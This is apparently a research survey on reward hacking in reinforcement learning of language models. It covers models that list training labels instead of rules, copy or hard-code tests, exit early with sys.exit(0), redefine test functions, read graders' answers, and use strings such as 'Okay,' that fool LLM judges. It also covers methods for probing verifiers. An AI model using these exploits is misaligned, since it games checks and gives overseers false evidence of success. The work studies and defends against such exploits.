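This means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and the colour of C is red. Some models instead gave answers like this:

```
eastbound(train0). eastbound(train1). eastbound(train2).
```

An answer that lists the eastbound trains by name only repeats labels from the prompt. It gives no way to classify a new train, but a verifier that checks only the labels of the trains in the prompt will accept it. The procedure is to find the trains labelled eastbound and list them, and the list is different for each puzzle unless two puzzles happen to use the same names with the same labels. GPT-5 also produced a version disguised as a rule, whose condition was a long list of alternatives, each naming one particular car.

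To count these shortcuts, the team renamed the trains and cars and checked each answer again. Renaming breaks an answer that lists names but not one that states a real rule. The team used 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers.

| Model | Shortcuts: basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
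| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |

Helff and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini produced 0, 32 and 84 shortcuts at low, medium and high reasoning effort, although their high-effort counts by tier add up to 83. With more reasoning, it also found many more real rules. GPT-5-nano is the extreme case, since a verifier that checked only the labels would pass it on about 77% of the hard puzzles, although it found a rule for just 3%.

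The models together took about 40 shortcuts on the two easier tiers and about 460 on the two harder ones. Nearly three-quarters of the total came from GPT-5-nano, but the pattern holds without that model, when the counts in the table are 4 and 128.

None of the models that the team classed as trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o and Ministral, took the shortcut. But the team had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo-3 models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts either, which weakens the comparison. Olmo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13 shortcuts.

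The team's training experiment gives better evidence that the verifier was responsible. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO on the puzzles for about 500 steps each, with a maximum reward of 10. The verifier that checks only the labels rewarded one copy, and the verifier that renames the trains and cars first rewarded the other. In both runs, the team tracked the reward each verifier would have given. In the labels-only run, the two scores rose together until around step 250. After that the labels-only score kept climbing while the other levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. In the other run the gap stayed near zero. Only the verifier differed, so the weak check very probably caused the shortcuts, though the team did just one run of each kind, on one fairly small model.

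### Procedures that use leaked answers

Copying tests and copying labels both take the answer from material the model can see. This suggests another way to restrict f, by requiring it to use information leaked by the verifier.

Some evidence supports this. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs written to handle unexpected tests. Read-only access stopped models from editing the tests, but not from special-casing them or overloading comparisons.

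Leaks are common in training environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026) found 60 environments that returned some form of the reference answer to the model, often through feedback or error messages. Other environments left the answer in Git, which stores a project's earlier and later versions. One set of tasks introduced each bug as an unsaved change, so the same command, `git checkout --`, restored different working code in each task. In another set, the finished implementation was still on the main branch in 519 of 2,698 tasks. *Maco-RL* (2026) also had to remove leaks and protect test files after its models began reward hacking.

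Models also find such answers during evaluations. In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, described how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had seen models obtain the implementation or answer used to check their work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task that required searching a 50-megabyte log and writing down the identifiers of certain entries. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 used two to list the task directory, find a file that the grader used internally, and copy the precomputed identifiers from it.

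This last case doesn't fit the definition of a strategy-level exploit, because the copied identifiers were correct. If y is the submitted file, then c = 1 and there is no accepted error. Thaman therefore scores correctness and exploitation separately, and o3's run counted as both a success and an exploit. The run would be an accepted error only if y were the whole record of what the model did, with c = 1 only if the model had searched the log. That definition makes sense in training, where the purpose is to teach the model to do the search, but then comparing outputs with the right answer can't reveal the error.

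Requiring a leak would also exclude the label shortcut. The labels in a train puzzle aren't leaked, since nobody could find the rule without them. The weakness is that the verifier checks only those labels. Visible tests are similar, because an honest programmer also uses them to work out what an ambiguous description means. Leaks explain many strategy-level exploits, but requiring one would make the definition too narrow.

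### Procedures that cost less than solving the task

The remaining restriction is that f should take less effort than solving the task, which would exclude both the endless search through strings and the spoiled solution. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) bases a detection method on this idea, assuming that models hack when the loophole is easier than the task. The method cuts a model's reasoning short at various points and measures how early the partial reasoning is enough to earn the reward. In one example, the problem's ID number gave away the answer.

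The label shortcuts fit this idea, since they became more common as the puzzles got harder. Thaman's results fit it too, because models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder variants.

Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern on SWE-bench, where models cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easier. They suggest that in a difficult repository, even cheating requires understanding the code, which may reconcile the two findings. Listing the eastbound trains takes about the same skill however complicated the rule is, so that shortcut becomes more attractive as the puzzles get harder, whereas special-casing a test deep inside Django gets harder along with the task.

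Models also sometimes seem to cheat before honest work has failed. In 16 of the 55 cheats that Ghosh analysed, the model wrote the special case into the first version of the program, before running any test. Some cheats also take considerable effort. To get past one pair of contradictory Django assertions, o3 wrote comparison methods that change how equality works after the program has compared two objects by order.

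The cost rule fails as a definition on the simplest example. `return a + b` is shorter than a table of the two visible sums, and `return s[::-1]` is shorter than a table of reversed strings. A model that copied the tests for these tasks would do more work than necessary, yet copying is the standard example of a strategy-level exploit. The work a task takes also depends on the model. GPT-5-nano may be unable to solve a puzzle that GPT-5 solves, so the same list of labels would be an exploit for one and not for the other.

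An exploit shouldn't contain a solution, as the cost rule implies, but it is better to require this directly. In a workable definition, f is a procedure that someone can state in a sentence or two, that the policy can carry out, that has high universality on tasks not used to find it, and that doesn't involve solving the task at any step. Copying tests, listing labels and moving the target all qualify, whether or not they save effort. The spoiled solution and the search through all strings don't qualify. Nor does "write the program carelessly", which is easy to state but produces programs that any reasonable set of tests will usually reject. It remains a matter of judgement how short the statement has to be and how much a procedure may vary between tasks before it becomes several procedures.

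## Cases that fall between the two kinds

Copying the expected values is a strategy-level exploit because the model has to write different values into each program. But a program can also do the copying itself. *EvilGenie* gives the model a folder for each task, and the visible tests are in a file called `test_cases.json`, which the submitted program can open when it runs. Suppose that every task calls a function named `solution` and that the file lists each test's input and expected output. Then this submission passes the visible tests of every task:

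```python
import json

def solution(s):
    for case in json.load(open("test_cases.json")):
        if case["input"] == s:
            return case["output"]
```

The code is the same for every task, so the exploit is output-level if "output" means the text the model writes. The values the code returns differ from task to task, just as they would if the model had typed them in. The classification therefore depends on whether "output" refers to the code or to the values it returns.

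### Same in what respect?

At least four things could count as the output: the text the model submits, the values its program returns, the files and calls the run leaves behind, and the reasoning the model writes before its answer. An exploit can be constant across inputs in one of these and vary in another.

Let y now stand for the complete record of an attempt, including all four, and let φ be a description, meaning a rule that keeps only some of that record. φ(y) might be the submitted text, the exit status, or a yes or no to whether the text contains a certain word. An exploit is input-independent relative to φ if

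`φ(y) is the same for every prompt x`

where y is the record that the exploit produces on x. The record has to include the run as well as the text. Otherwise two identical texts would match under every description, and the program above could not have constant text and varying values.

"Input" here means the prompt. A program also receives inputs from the tests, but its text is trivially the same for all of them because the model wrote it before the tests ran.

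If an exploit is constant under one description, it is also constant under any summary of that description. For example, if the whole text is the same on every task, so is its first line. Intermediate cases exist because an exploit can be constant under a summary but vary under the full description.

### How much the output depends on the prompt

Policies sample their responses, so they rarely meet the strict condition. For example, a policy might answer every question with either "Solution" or a lone colon, chosen at random. Its output varies but doesn't depend on the question.

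Mutual information covers this case. The mutual information between x and φ(y) measures how much knowing φ(y) helps in guessing which prompt the policy was given. It is zero when the policy produces each value of φ(y) with the same frequency on every prompt. A constant φ(y) is the special case with only one value.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, apply this to the reasoning of language-model agents during reinforcement learning. With X for what the model has seen and Z for its reasoning, they use the standard identity

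`H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)`

Here H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning, a measure of its total variety. I(X; Z) is the mutual information between the prompt and the reasoning, and H(Z | X) is the variety that remains between attempts at the same prompt. For the policy that picks "Solution" or a colon at random, H(Z) is 1 bit, all of it from H(Z | X), and the mutual information is zero.

The team found that trained agents can drift towards this condition, which it calls template collapse. The reasoning looks varied but would suit any prompt. Trainers who track only the variety within each prompt will miss it, since that variety can stay high. To detect it, the team samples reasoning for each of P prompts, then computes the probability the policy gives each piece of reasoning under every prompt. If the reasoning reflects its own prompt, that prompt should usually give it the highest probability.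 If it carries no information about the prompt, this happens only one time in P, or 1.56% of the time with 64 prompts.

Template collapse is not an exploit, since a verifier may well reject the answers that come with such reasoning, but the same measure applies to exploits. If the three toy tasks are equally likely, a policy that always submits a bare `sys.exit(0)` has zero mutual information between prompt and text. A policy that always copies the tests has log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, because each table identifies its task. This is the maximum for three tasks. A policy that chooses between the two at random with equal probability has 0.79 bits.

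The measure still depends on φ. If the policy puts the exit inside a function named after the task, the figure for the full text goes back up to 1.58 bits, because the name alone identifies the task. The program then scores as high as a lookup table, although only its first line varies. Both score zero when measured on the exit status.

### Fixed text that returns different values

o3 used a trick like the program that reads the test file, according to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and the scoring code compared its result with a correct answer. o3's program searched the call stack, the record of functions currently running, for the answer that the scoring code had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled the synchronisation that the scorer needed to measure the running time, so the program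 seemed to take almost no time.

The program runs the same search whatever numbers the scorer uses, but the answer it returns depends on those numbers. As with the identifiers that o3 copied in Thaman's benchmark, the answer is correct, and the faults are how the program got it and the false timing. This was a single task, and o3 would have had to fit the search into a different function for another one.

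The opposite combination is also possible. One of EleutherAI's verifiers passes the submission the same inputs it uses to compute the expected output, and the submission can alter them. A program could empty every list it receives and then return the right answer for an empty list. That answer would be the same on every test of a task, but the model would have to write a different one for a task that asks for a sum than for one that asks for a sorted list.

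It also matters whether the model or the program reads the test file. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes agents that open the file, find the expected values and write them into their code as special cases. Both methods use the same leaked file, but when the model reads it, the resulting text differs for each task. The paper also lists a separate kind of hardcoding, in which the agent takes the values from a worked example in the problem statement without opening any file. The two kinds can produce identical code, and then only the record of the agent's calls would distinguish them.

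### A fixed piece inside changing text

The prompt in the training environment of Jose and Stastny includes an example of the early exit, for a task that asks whether one list contains another:

```python
def is_sublist(lst, sublst):
    import sys
    sys.exit(0)
```

The first line comes from the task, and the other two would be the same for any task. Those two lines are a constant fragment, which is fixed text that gets a response accepted even though the rest of the response varies. Their effect is also constant. When the first assertion calls the function, the process ends with status zero.

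Whether the program passes on every task depends on where the fragment is placed. In the toy harness, this program would fail on the addition task because it doesn't define `add`. If the exit came after the function instead of inside it, the process would end before reaching any test, and the same text would pass on every task. A policy could then write a different attempt for each task and end each one with the exit. Its output would depend on the prompt, yet every one of its programs would have a universality near 1. Universality can therefore differ from input independence, because it measures what the verifier accepts rather than what the policy produces.

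A fragment can have its own universality, which is the fraction of prompts on which adding it to a wrong response changes the verdict from rejected to accepted. The response must be wrong to begin with, because a correct vowel counter that ends with `sys.exit(0)` contains the fragment but is not an accepted error.

Sometimes the prompt supplies part of the fragment. In the coding environment used in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), each problem statement includes the name of the function that will evaluate the solution, `run_tests()`. If the submission defines its own function with that name, the new definition replaces the real one and the real tests never run. Some models left the function empty, some printed the test values without checking them, and some wrote tests that agreed with their own wrong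 solution. The function's name and the effect of bypassing the real tests stayed the same.

During training, the function named in the prompt is always `run_tests`. For evaluation, the team draws the name from eleven others, such as `verify_answer` and `check_solution`, to make sure that the model hasn't just learned to define `run_tests` every time. A model with that habit and a model that redefines whichever function the prompt names could write exactly the same programs throughout training. When the prompt names `check_solution`, only the second model's exploit still works, because the first model's definition replaces nothing. The training outputs alone therefore can't show whether the model has learned a constant fragment or a procedure. Whether an exploit is input-independent depends on the set of prompts as well as on how the exploit is described.

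Keywords are the simplest fragments. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with verifiers that accept any answer containing a chosen word. In their sample output for "Certainly", the model opens with that word and then solves the problem correctly, reaching 79.637, so the response is not an accepted error. In the sample for "python", the model writes some Python code, makes up the code's output, and ends with −33.054 for the same problem. Both words are constant fragments, but in the "python" sample the model also changed how it answered the problem.

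In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a model writes short pieces of prose, such as one on the benefits of exercise, and earns a hidden reward for including a word such as "silver". The paper explicitly defines a hack as any response that contains the word, whatever the rest contains. This makes hacks easy to count but gives little information about how else the text has changed. When the team rewarded "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest, the frequencies of nine other tracked words shifted by more than five percentage points, whereas rewarding "copper" had almost no such effect.

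Fragments also work against judges that give scores. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) lists attack phrases of one to four words, such as "outstandingly superexcellently", that raise the score of whatever text they are added to. The phrases differ between set-ups, so a fragment found for one set-up may not work in another.

### Values typed in by hand

Copying the visible tests of the vowel task with plain conditions looks like this:

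```python
def count_vowels(s):
    if s == "banana":
        return 3
    if s == "hello":
        return 2
```

When a program copies the inputs and expected values of two tests from the prompt, no fragment of it would earn a reward on another task. But if we replace each copied value with its place in the prompt, the program becomes "if the input is the first test's input, return the first test's expected value", and likewise for the second test. This version is the same for every task with two tests.

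This description depends on the prompt as well as the record, so it is φ(x, y) and not φ(y). Similarly, the monitor that Khalifa and colleagues use on coding benchmarks can flag a program for copying specific values from the visible tests, whatever those values are. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) defines hardcoded outputs as `f(x) = lookup_table[x]`, where x is a test input. The formula is the same for all tasks, although the contents of the table differ.

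A description that uses the prompt needs the same limits as a procedure, because otherwise a list of unrelated bugs would again count as constant.

Here are the five cases at each level:

| Exploit | Submitted text | Constant fragment | Returned values | Calls and effects | Reasoning that would do for every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that reads the test file | Constant | The whole program | Vary | Opens the test file each time | Look the answers up in the file |
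| Task-specific code with an early exit | Varies | `sys.exit(0)` | None reach the tests | Always ends with status zero before any check | Exit before the checks |
| Redefined test function | Varies | The definition's first line, if the name never changes | Vary, but the real tests never see them | Real tests never run | Define the function that the prompt names |
| Keyword in a normal answer | Varies | The keyword | Final answers vary | No change to the check | Include the keyword |
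| Values typed in by hand | Varies | None | Vary | Tests run normally | Copy the expected values |

The last column gives reasoning that would be enough to produce each exploit, but the exploits don't require it. A model could produce any of them after a long analysis of the task, or with no written reasoning at all, as in the experiments where Wong and colleagues trained their model without it.

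The term "output-level", used without qualification, is best kept for exploits where the whole submitted text can stay the same. By that rule, the program that reads the test file is output-level and the typed values are strategy-level. The early exit in task-specific code and the keyword are constant fragments. The redefined test function is a constant fragment if its name stays the same and a strategy-level exploit if the name varies.

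### Is this only a choice of description?

If the answer depends on φ, the distinction may seem to reflect the choice of description more than the exploit. Any exploit is constant under a coarse enough φ. The verifier's verdict is one such φ, since it treats all accepted responses as the same, even when they exploit unrelated bugs. A fine enough φ makes almost any exploit vary. For example, a policy could put each task's title in a comment above `sys.exit(0)`, and the text would then differ on every prompt, though the exploit would work exactly as before.

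This objection is correct that no exploit is input-independent in an absolute sense, but the classification isn't arbitrary in practice, because each detection method fixes its description in advance. A fixed-response probe compares whole texts. In *EvilGenie*, the hidden tests check returned values, the file check detects edits to the test files, and the judge model reads the final solution. The file check in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* uses even less information. It compares a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of each test file before and after the run, so two edits with no text in common count as the same event. It also flags runs in which the model edited the tests but solved the problem correctly, so a record can match the description without containing an accepted error.

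*EvilGenie* puts programs that read the test file and programs with values typed into the code in one category, "hardcoded test cases". This grouping makes sense for its hidden tests, which are in a separate file, because both kinds of program will probably fail them. A fixed-response probe would separate the two kinds, since only a program that reads the file can pass on every task.

Arguments about learning also rely on a particular description, though it can be harder to identify. In their multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues track identical strings, and they list as a limitation that this leaves out "a shared way of going wrong".

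Yet their explanation of why rewards carry over from one prompt to another relies on cross-prompt coherence rather than identical strings. Coherence is the degree to which reinforcing a behaviour on one prompt also makes it more likely on others, and they attribute it to how the model computes a response. For example, 3 × 8 and 4 × 6 have the same correct answer, but a reward for "24" on one may not help much with the other. A wrong answer is coherent if the model produces it by the same internal process on every prompt. The description that matters for learning would then be of the model's internal computation, which no column in the table records. Identical text is some evidence of a shared computation, but the model might also use the same computation to write programs with different typed values.

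## What probing a verifier before training can find

A fixed-response probe needs only a verifier and a list of tasks, so a tester can run it before training starts. The tester picks a response, submits it unchanged to every task, and counts the acceptances. Common choices are an empty answer, an agent that does nothing (a no-op), a master key such as a lone colon, and a response written for some other task. These are wrong on nearly every task, so almost any acceptance is a case of the verifier accepting a wrong response, and nobody has to grade the responses. The fraction of tasks on which the response is accepted estimates its universality.

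The toy harness rejects all of them. An empty file and a program that reverses strings both fail the addition task because neither defines `add`, so the first assertion stops the program with an error. A lone colon isn't valid Python. A tester who tried only these responses would miss that `sys.exit(0)` passes every task.

### Agents that do nothing

The best-known result from this kind of probe comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customers' requests, such as changes to airline bookings. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

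The empty agent passes because some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. A good agent would refuse and leave the booking as it was, which is also the result of doing nothing. Whether these passes are accepted errors depends on what counts as correct, as with the policy that always answers "yes". The empty agent is right if the task is only to leave the booking unchanged, but all of these passes are errors if the agent must also recognise that the rules forbid the change.

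Some newer projects run a no-op check before they accept a task. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a system that generates training tasks for computer-use agents. The system keeps a task only if its evaluator scores the untouched starting state 0, a successful final state 1, and each of several altered states below 1. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) have a coding agent write verifiers, and they request a new version if the first one accepts a candidate known to be wrong, such as the starting state.

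For software repairs, *Veritas* also tests verifiers on the correct patch with one of its added lines removed. This near miss differs from task to task, so it can expose weaknesses that no fixed response would, but creating it requires a correct solution.

A do-nothing agent can't reveal weaknesses that an agent must act to exploit. Zhang, Bai and colleagues mention an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, without solving any task. It worked because the official verifiers ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify. A do-nothing agent would miss this exploit because its empty patch leaves the container unchanged.

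### Zero acceptances on 300 tasks

In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) ran a no-op agent on ERP-Bench, their benchmark of purchasing and manufacturing work in business software, and it scored zero on all 300 tasks. They also replayed a known correct solution to each task, and all 300 received full reward, which rules out a verifier that rejects everything.

Suppose a response has universality u and the tester draws n tasks independently at random. The verifier then rejects the response on all of them with probability (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the upper limit on u at 95% confidence:

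`u_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

| Tasks, with no acceptances | Upper limit on universality |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For large n the limit is about 3/n. It applies to further tasks from the same source, since the no-op agent's universality on the 300 tasks themselves is zero. The limit also assumes independence, but Rana and Ivanov generated their tasks from 29 workflow patterns. If tasks from the same pattern always got the same verdict, the benchmark would amount to 29 observations, and the limit would be 9.8%.

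A tester who has thought of an output-level exploit needs very few tasks to catch it. If a verifier accepts a string on half of all tasks, the chance that it rejects the string on five random tasks in a row is only about 3%. The hard part is choosing which strings to test, because a verifier that rejects one may still accept another.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested judges of mathematical answers on 471 problems with fourteen kinds of worthless response, nearly all of them fixed strings. The 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted an opening brace on 84.7% of the problems, "Thought process:" on 3.2%, a fake system notice on 0.6%, and almost nothing else. If they had left out the brace, they would have found almost no fault in this judge. Testers also can't assume that similar strings are accepted equally often, because the acceptance rate of a single string differed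 from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points.

A count of zero can also mean that the verifier never checked the answer. The open-source validator jsonschema accepted none of the 80 faulty tool calls (structured requests to run a program) that Ray submitted, but it couldn't parse any of them either. The result therefore doesn't show that it would reject a readable request with the wrong contents. Replaying correct solutions, as Rana and Ivanov did, guards against this mistake.

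A clean result also doesn't rule out procedures that exploit the verifier across tasks, because the lookup table for `reverse` is accepted on only one task, even if the copying would work on many.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber made a similar point about language datasets in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019). A partial-input baseline is a model that sees only part of each question, such as a conclusion without the statement it is supposed to follow from. If it scores well, the dataset contains a shortcut, but a low score doesn't rule one out, because the shortcut may use the missing part. A fixed response uses no part of the prompt, so it can't reveal an exploit that depends on reading the prompt.

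### Searching for strings that a judge accepts

The judge itself can be used to find more strings. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, started with 50 questions and had the judge model predict how a solution might begin. At each step they kept the most probable continuations, up to a length of seven tokens. They put each candidate into the full judging prompt as the entire response and kept those that changed the verdict from "No" to "Yes".

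They ran this search on six general-purpose models with four sets of problems each. In 22 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set, the judge accepted at least one string in the pool for more than 90% of the problems. Counted the same way, the ten master keys of Zhao and colleagues averaged between 54% and 72% on three of the sets and 96.5% on the fourth, GSM8K. A search can miss strings that people already know, since on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B the master keys reached 99.2% and the searched pool 69.3%.

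The 90% figure isn't the universality of any string. It counts a problem as soon as one string in the pool works on it, so it corresponds to "some response for each prompt" and not to "one response for all prompts". The difference is large for Llama-3.3-70B on the MATH problems:

| Strings in the pool | Problems on which the judge accepts at least one |
|---|---|
| Best 1 | 32.7% |
| Best 10 | 61.5% |
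| Best 70 | 71.0% |
| All 936 | 99.85% |

Across the models and problem sets, the median acceptance rate for a single string was 30.3%, too low for an output-level exploit, but a tenth of the strings had rates above 80.7%. Qwen3-30B accepted "Okay," (including the comma) on 85% of MATH problems and 87% of GSM8K problems.

Li, Wu and Liu also added the strings to the end of wrong solutions, which tests them as constant fragments. The judges accepted the strings much less often in this position. At least one string worked on 58.1% of problems for Omni-Judge and 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, but on at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges.

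#### The exploit that training found

The team then trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, as did three of ten on GSM8K. The threshold for collapse was low: a run counted if the judge accepted at least 200 incorrect outputs out of 8,000 (2.5%). The number varied widely between runs, and the worst GSM8K run had 5,629.

The policy wrote nothing in 88% of the accepted errors. The search tried only strings of one to seven tokens, so it never tested the empty response, which a tester would normally submit first. Some of the other outputs resembled strings from the search, such as fragments of the hidden formatting that marks each speaker's turn in a chat.

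Fine-tuning the judge on the discovered strings, labelled as wrong, prevented collapse in all twenty repeated runs. On MATH, it cut the average number of accepted errors from 655 to 42. Across both sets of problems, the number of empty outputs the judge accepted fell from 11,594 to 74, although none of the training strings was empty.

But the hardened judges still accepted some new strings. A fresh search on two other models produced 3,954 strings that the first search had missed. For 8.75% to 31% of problems, depending on the judge and how the team had hardened it, at least one of these strings worked. Because the rates count a problem if any string worked, they overstate the danger from any single string. Searching the predictions of two of the hardened judges had found nothing that worked, so finding nothing in a judge's own predictions doesn't rule out working strings that another model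 would write.

#### A judge that passed the probe and failed in training

General-Verifier, a model built for checking answers, is the clearest example of a verifier that did well under probing but failed in training. Strings found on the other models worked on it for fewer than 4% of problems in every set. When Li, Wu and Liu used it as the reward, all five runs collapsed, and about half of the outputs were errors that it accepted. If a solution broke off before giving an answer, General-Verifier sometimes made one up while grading and then approved the solution.

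The exploit of starting a solution and stopping early produces different text on each problem, so a list of fixed strings cannot contain it. Results for fixed strings may also depend on the set-up. In this study, General-Verifier never accepted any of the ten master keys on the AIME problems, but Zhao and colleagues found that a judge of the same name accepted one of them on most of those problems.

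### How often the policy writes the string

A judge can have a serious weakness that a particular policy never uses, because the policy almost never writes the necessary text. Lyu and colleagues therefore measured both how often a judge accepts a pattern and how often the policy produces it before training. They call the product, scaled to one training step, the pattern's exposure. With 256 responses per step, it is

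`exposure = 256 × p × a`

where p is the share of the policy's responses that follow the pattern and a is the judge's acceptance rate. This is the number of rewarded uses to expect in the first step.

Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rarely produced any of the fourteen patterns on its own (19 of 174,760 responses). The team therefore fine-tuned it to write them at various low rates before reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests the formula more than it shows what happens in ordinary training.

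Exploits took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to take hold had the highest acceptance rate in 6 of those runs and the highest exposure in all 12. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. A string with a 90% acceptance rate has an exposure of 1.92 when the policy writes it in about 0.8% of its responses.

Exposure predicts only which pattern comes first. In four more runs, the team paired a pattern the policy wrote more often with one the judge accepted more often. The more frequent pattern dominated first in all four runs, but the more widely accepted one later replaced it in three. A tester who drops a widely accepted string from the list because the policy rarely writes it could therefore miss the exploit that eventually dominates.

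### Templates that change with the task

To probe for a procedure, the tester has to write it as a program that produces a new response for each task. Ray did this with mutation templates, which are rules for turning a task and its correct answer into a response with a particular fault. For each type of task, Ray gave the same responses to a deliberately buggy verifier and a stricter one. The table shows averages over ten runs.

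| Verifier | Examples of the faults | Wrong responses per run | Accepted by the buggy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical answers | Contradictory answers, approximate numbers | 120 | 83.2% |
| Tool calls | Wrong tool, wrong values, duplicate fields | 500 | 86.9% |
| Code | Copied test values, printed answers, missed special cases | 100 | 55.7% |

The stricter verifiers accepted none of these responses. The rates show that a template can find a bug the tester already suspects, but not how common such errors are in practice, since Ray wrote the bugs and chose faults that would trigger them.

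Math-Verify, an existing open-source library, accepted 10 of 60 responses that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the correct value in ordinary text but didn't mark it as the final answer. Accepting them was either an error or a reasonable tolerance, depending on what the task required.

One of Ray's code templates hard-codes the visible tests, so it directly probes for the standard strategy-level exploit. Adding checks one at a time showed which faults each one stopped. The buggy code verifier accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. It accepted 26 once it stopped counting printed text as an answer, and none once hidden tests were added.

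The calculation for fixed responses also works for a template. If a script that copies the tests is never accepted on 300 tasks, its universality is probably below 1%. A different script for the same idea might be accepted more often, for example one that puts the values in conditions instead of a table. Grading a template also takes more work than grading a fixed response such as a colon, because a copied table is sometimes a correct program, as in the logical negation task.

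Some templates use information that the policy doesn't have. Ray's buggy mathematics verifier accepts a response that contains the correct number before a different final answer. A tester can write such responses from the answer key, but a policy would usually have to solve the problem first. Triggering the bug this way isn't a strategy-level exploit as defined here, because it requires solving the task.

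### Samples from the starting model

Zhang tested the original MBPP exercises without guessing what an exploit would look like. Before training, the starting model wrote 16 programs for each exercise. Zhang ran each program against the few original tests and about 105 extra tests. Among the programs that pass the original tests, the share that fail the extra ones is the exercise's leakiness. If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 0.4.

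To see whether leakiness predicts what happens in training, Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 exercises, using the original tests to reward one copy and the extra tests to reward the other. Zhang kept everything else the same and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

Exercises that leaked more in the audit before training usually had a larger share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training. The rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On exercises where the audit had found a leak, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

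Many of these failures were caused by faults in the extra tests. Just under half of the flagged programs were actually wrong, and in repeats with two other models the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%. As in the 400-step runs, the share of accepted errors didn't grow in 800-step runs with these two models, but the test was sensitive enough to be convincing for only one of them. On exercises outside the training set, the copy trained on the weaker tests finished only 0.20 percentage points behind.

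Most of what this audit found seems to be instance-specific. The largest recurring group of wrong programs contained 55 programs, all different, and Zhang looked for signs of deliberate hacking and found none. If the starting model had copied test values, the audit would have found that in the same samples, provided the extra tests used other inputs.

An estimate of leakiness from sixteen samples can be far off, especially on hard exercises. Zhang calculates that if only four programs pass the original tests and none of them fails the extra ones, the true leakiness could still be as high as 60%. Training later revealed incorrect programs that passed the original tests on 74 exercises where sampling had found none.

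Pooling samples across exercises makes it easier to detect procedures that the model can use on any exercise. Suppose the starting model copies the tests once in a thousand attempts, whatever the exercise. The chance of seeing this at least once is 1.6% among the 16 programs for one exercise, but 98% among all 4,000 programs for 250 exercises. A tester would therefore do better to group the accepted errors by method than to look only at the rate for each exercise. If the model copies the tests only once in 100,000 attempts, however, the chance of seeing it among all 4,000 programs is just 4%.

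Sampling the starting model also can't show what the policy will write after training changes it. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs, while the outputs a verifier judges during training keep shifting. They suspect that audits before training understate the problem, but nobody had measured this directly.

### Attacking one task at a time

A more aggressive approach is to ask a capable model to break each verifier. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) gave Claude models 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, together with the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct patch. The models had to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs.

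Such a rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Without the excerpt from the correct patch, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of the tasks. That setup is closer to what a policy faces in training, although the attacker could still read the tests.

Each passing patch has to be checked to make sure it is wrong, because some apparent exploits are correct fixes. The first version of Rajan's paper put the rate for Sonnet 4 at 28.6%, but on three of the 14 tasks the patch counted as an exploit was the correct fix. When Sonnet 5.5 didn't see the excerpt, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix. Rajan therefore runs each patch and the correct one on new inputs and compares their behaviour. Some differences may be harmless, and the 57.8% falls to 21.8% if only differences on inputs described in the original problem report count.

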